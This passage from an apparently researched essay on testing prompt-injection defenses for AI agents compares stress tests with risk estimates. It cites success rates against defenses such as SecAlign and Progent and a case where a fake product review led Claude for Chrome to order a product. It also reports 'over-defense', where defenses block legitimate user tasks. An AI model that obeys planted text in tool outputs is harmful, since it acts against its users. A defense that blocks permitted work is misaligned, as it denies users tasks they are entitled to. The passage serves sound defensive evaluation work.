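Worst-case tests can also reveal weaknesses that easier tests miss. Pandya and colleagues attacked SecAlign, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions in data. In earlier tests, SecAlign had stopped nearly all attacks, including strong automated ones. Their attack succeeded 75% of the time against Mistral and 57% against Llama 3, both trained with SecAlign. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to 12 published defenses beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

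Mistral and Llama 3 have downloadable versions, so an outsider could study such models closely. An outsider is much less likely to know everything else in a victim's context window. Still, a company that relied on SecAlign's earlier scores would have trusted it too much.

Pandya and colleagues also argue that attackers generally face no limit on the length of their text, partly because context windows keep growing, but this is wrong for some slots. An outsider can write at most 18 characters in a UK payment reference, however large the model's context window is.

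### What it costs to distrust everything

Treating every tool output as hostile can make an agent less useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed with different defenses when nobody was attacking it:

| Defense | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Sanitizer, which rewrites tool outputs | 74% |
| Minimizer, which removes unneeded private data from tool requests | 70% |
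| Sanitizer and minimizer | 58% |
| Detector for prompt injection | 41% |

The first two figures each have a margin of error of more than five points, so the actual loss from the sanitizer could be small. The loss from the detector is clearly large.

Narisetty and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against a set of rules. In their test on a small model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 27.1% of users' tasks under attack, down from 45.2%. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. They note that when Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-tested Progent and other systems on more realistic tasks in *AgentDyn*, they documented "over-defense", in which a defense blocks legitimate work.

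The OpenClaw study tried protecting the agent's files from changes. This blocked 97% of malicious injections but also prevented legitimate updates.

Some tasks can't be done unless an outsider's text influences the agent. If a user asks an agent to add any meeting requests in today's email to the calendar, a stranger's email has to lead to a calendar entry. Some defenses ask the user to approve each such action, but people who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defenses that control an agent's actions.

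One partial answer is to require every action to follow from the user's own request, as *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes. Under this rule, the agent could add the meeting but couldn't follow the email's instruction to forward the inbox. It could still add a meeting that a stranger had invented.

How much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on its design. Chang and colleagues tested several defenses on 40 modified AgentDojo cases. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against both PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions, and a small text classifier. But the agent completed 90% of users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the classifier. DualView also seems to protect an agent without making it much less useful. The evidence is therefore stronger against crude ways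 of distrusting everything than against the principle of doing so.

### Defenses that need to know the source

Some defenses treat text differently depending on its source, and a test can't score them fairly unless it specifies how much the system trusts each source. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a model that uses the origin of each piece of text to try to stop untrusted text from acting as an instruction, while still using it as information. *Beyond Instruction Override* includes a simpler version, in which written instructions tell the agent to give more weight to the system's authoritative records than to other content in tool outputs.

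AgentDojo doesn't specify which of its sources the system trusts, so researchers have to decide. *Twin Agent* (2026), for example, treats all tool outputs as untrusted. This is reasonable, but a real company might trust its internal email or records.

The choice can determine the score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks, 30 of them in slots that a company trusts, and an undefended model follows half of the attacks in every slot. A defense blocks all instructions from untrusted sources and none from trusted ones. If the tester labels every source as untrusted, the attack success rate is zero. With the company's own labels, 15 of the 30 attacks in trusted slots succeed, so the rate is 15%. But if outsiders can't get text into those 30 slots, the 15% doesn't measure the risk from outsiders either.

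Labels in real systems can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed does not fully specify how labels are assigned. One of them treats text as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A fair test of a label-based defense therefore needs some cases with correct labels and some where outside text is wrongly labeled as trusted.

### Stress tests and risk estimates

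The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a test. A stress test looks for any condition under which a defense fails, while a risk estimate also needs the chance that this condition arises. For an attempt through slot s,

P(harm through s) = wₛ × fₛ

Here wₛ combines P(placed), P(survives) and P(read), and fₛ combines P(followed) and P(takes effect).

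Suppose that fₛ, the chance that injected text causes harm once the agent reads it, is 60% for a company's policy page and 5% for a support ticket. No outsider can get text into the policy page, and a ticket's text reaches the agent 20% of the time. A stranger's chance of causing harm is therefore zero through the page and 1% through the ticket. A stress test, which assumes write access, would report the 60%. Both results are correct, and the company can use the 60% to decide how carefully to guard the page.

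A low success rate in a worst-case test is good evidence of low risk if the attacks were strong, because a real outsider would have less access and knowledge. A high rate doesn't show high risk without an estimate of wₛ. In a limited test, a high rate is a serious warning, but a low rate is reassuring only while the barriers stay in place. For example, CompSec Lab @ SNU, a research group at Seoul National University, made three web agents click buttons their users never intended by using a single fake product review, which takes no special access to post. When a user asked Claude for Chrome to summarize the reviews on a page, it ordered a product.

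Researchers on both sides accept some of this. The StakeBench team use attacks placed in the user's own request as a stronger reference condition, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker is often unrealistic. In their self-reflection paper, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with only realistic access. But they create training examples by planting text at random positions in tool outputs, and they test the trained models on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which include slots that outsiders cannot write to.

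That is a sensible way to train a model to resist many kinds of attack. The training cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 7.59% to 1.26%. The drop is evidence of greater resistance, but 1.26% isn't an estimate of how often a stranger could succeed.

Testers should also consider improving the attacks, which can make a stress test harder without giving the attacker more access. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 of the original AgentDojo cases that Chang and colleagues selected, but 17.5% of the attacks succeeded after the researchers rewrote them to fit the subject of the user's task, among other changes.

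Some tests combine realistic and worst-case assumptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan test that used 85 recorded agent runs. Gray Swan planted text only in places that any malicious actor could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The first rule makes the test more realistic, but the second excludes payment references and other short fields. Gray Swan also replayed each run from the point where the planted text appeared, so the agent was certain to see it. Because the report states these rules, readers can tell which parts of the attacker's job the test skipped.

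### Facts that a test report should include

Chang and colleagues want benchmark builders and defense developers to state which kinds of attack they cover and which they leave out. Their attack categories don't include who could have written the text, so a report needs to add that information. StakeBench's template for each case records the surface, the location of the planted text and the attacker's goal, but it has no field for the account, purchase or approval the attacker would need.

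Existing studies show better ways to report what the attacker knows. Gong and colleagues list the information they gave the model that wrote the attacks separately from what the benchmark's builders could see. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates access to the model from knowledge of the user's task. Reports should state these two separately, because an outsider might be able to download a model without knowing what anyone will ask it to do.

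As an example, suppose that a hotel uses an agent that reads the notes on each day's bookings and can email guests. Its testers produce a risk estimate for the "special requests" field on the booking form and a stress test for an internal policy page. **All the entries are invented.**

| Fact | Risk estimate: special requests | Stress test: policy page |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write in the slot | Anyone who books a room | Three managers |
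| Prerequisites | A booking with a valid card; cancellation is free | A manager's login, which the test assumes |
| Filters passed | A fraud check, which let through 40 of 50 test bookings | None; testers inserted the text directly |
| Field limits | 500 characters of plain text | None |
| Chance of exposure | The agent read the notes on 38 of the 40 bookings | Certain |
| Attacker's knowledge | The hotel's public website | The user's request, the agent's tools and its defenses |
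| Source label | Trusted, as part of the booking record | Trusted |
| Attempts per case | One | Up to ten |
| Success once the agent reads the text | 12 of 300 cases (4%) | 90 of 300 cases (30%) |

For a stranger who makes one booking, the estimated chance of causing harm is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.04, or about 3%. The testers used harmless notes to measure delivery, so the true figure could be lower if the fraud check stops some attack text. The estimate applies only to the hotel's settings on the day of the test.

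The 30% is useful for comparing defenses, but to estimate its risk, the hotel would also need to estimate how often someone might misuse or steal a manager's login. A CVSS rating would record the difference in privileges between the two slots, but not the fraud check's pass rate or what the attacker knew.

The table also shows that the hotel's software treats the special requests field as trusted, although any guest can write in it. Neither success rate would reveal this problem. The hotel could label the field as untrusted and run both tests again. If the agent has a defense that relies on source labels, the 4% success rate might fall, while the policy page result should stay about the same.
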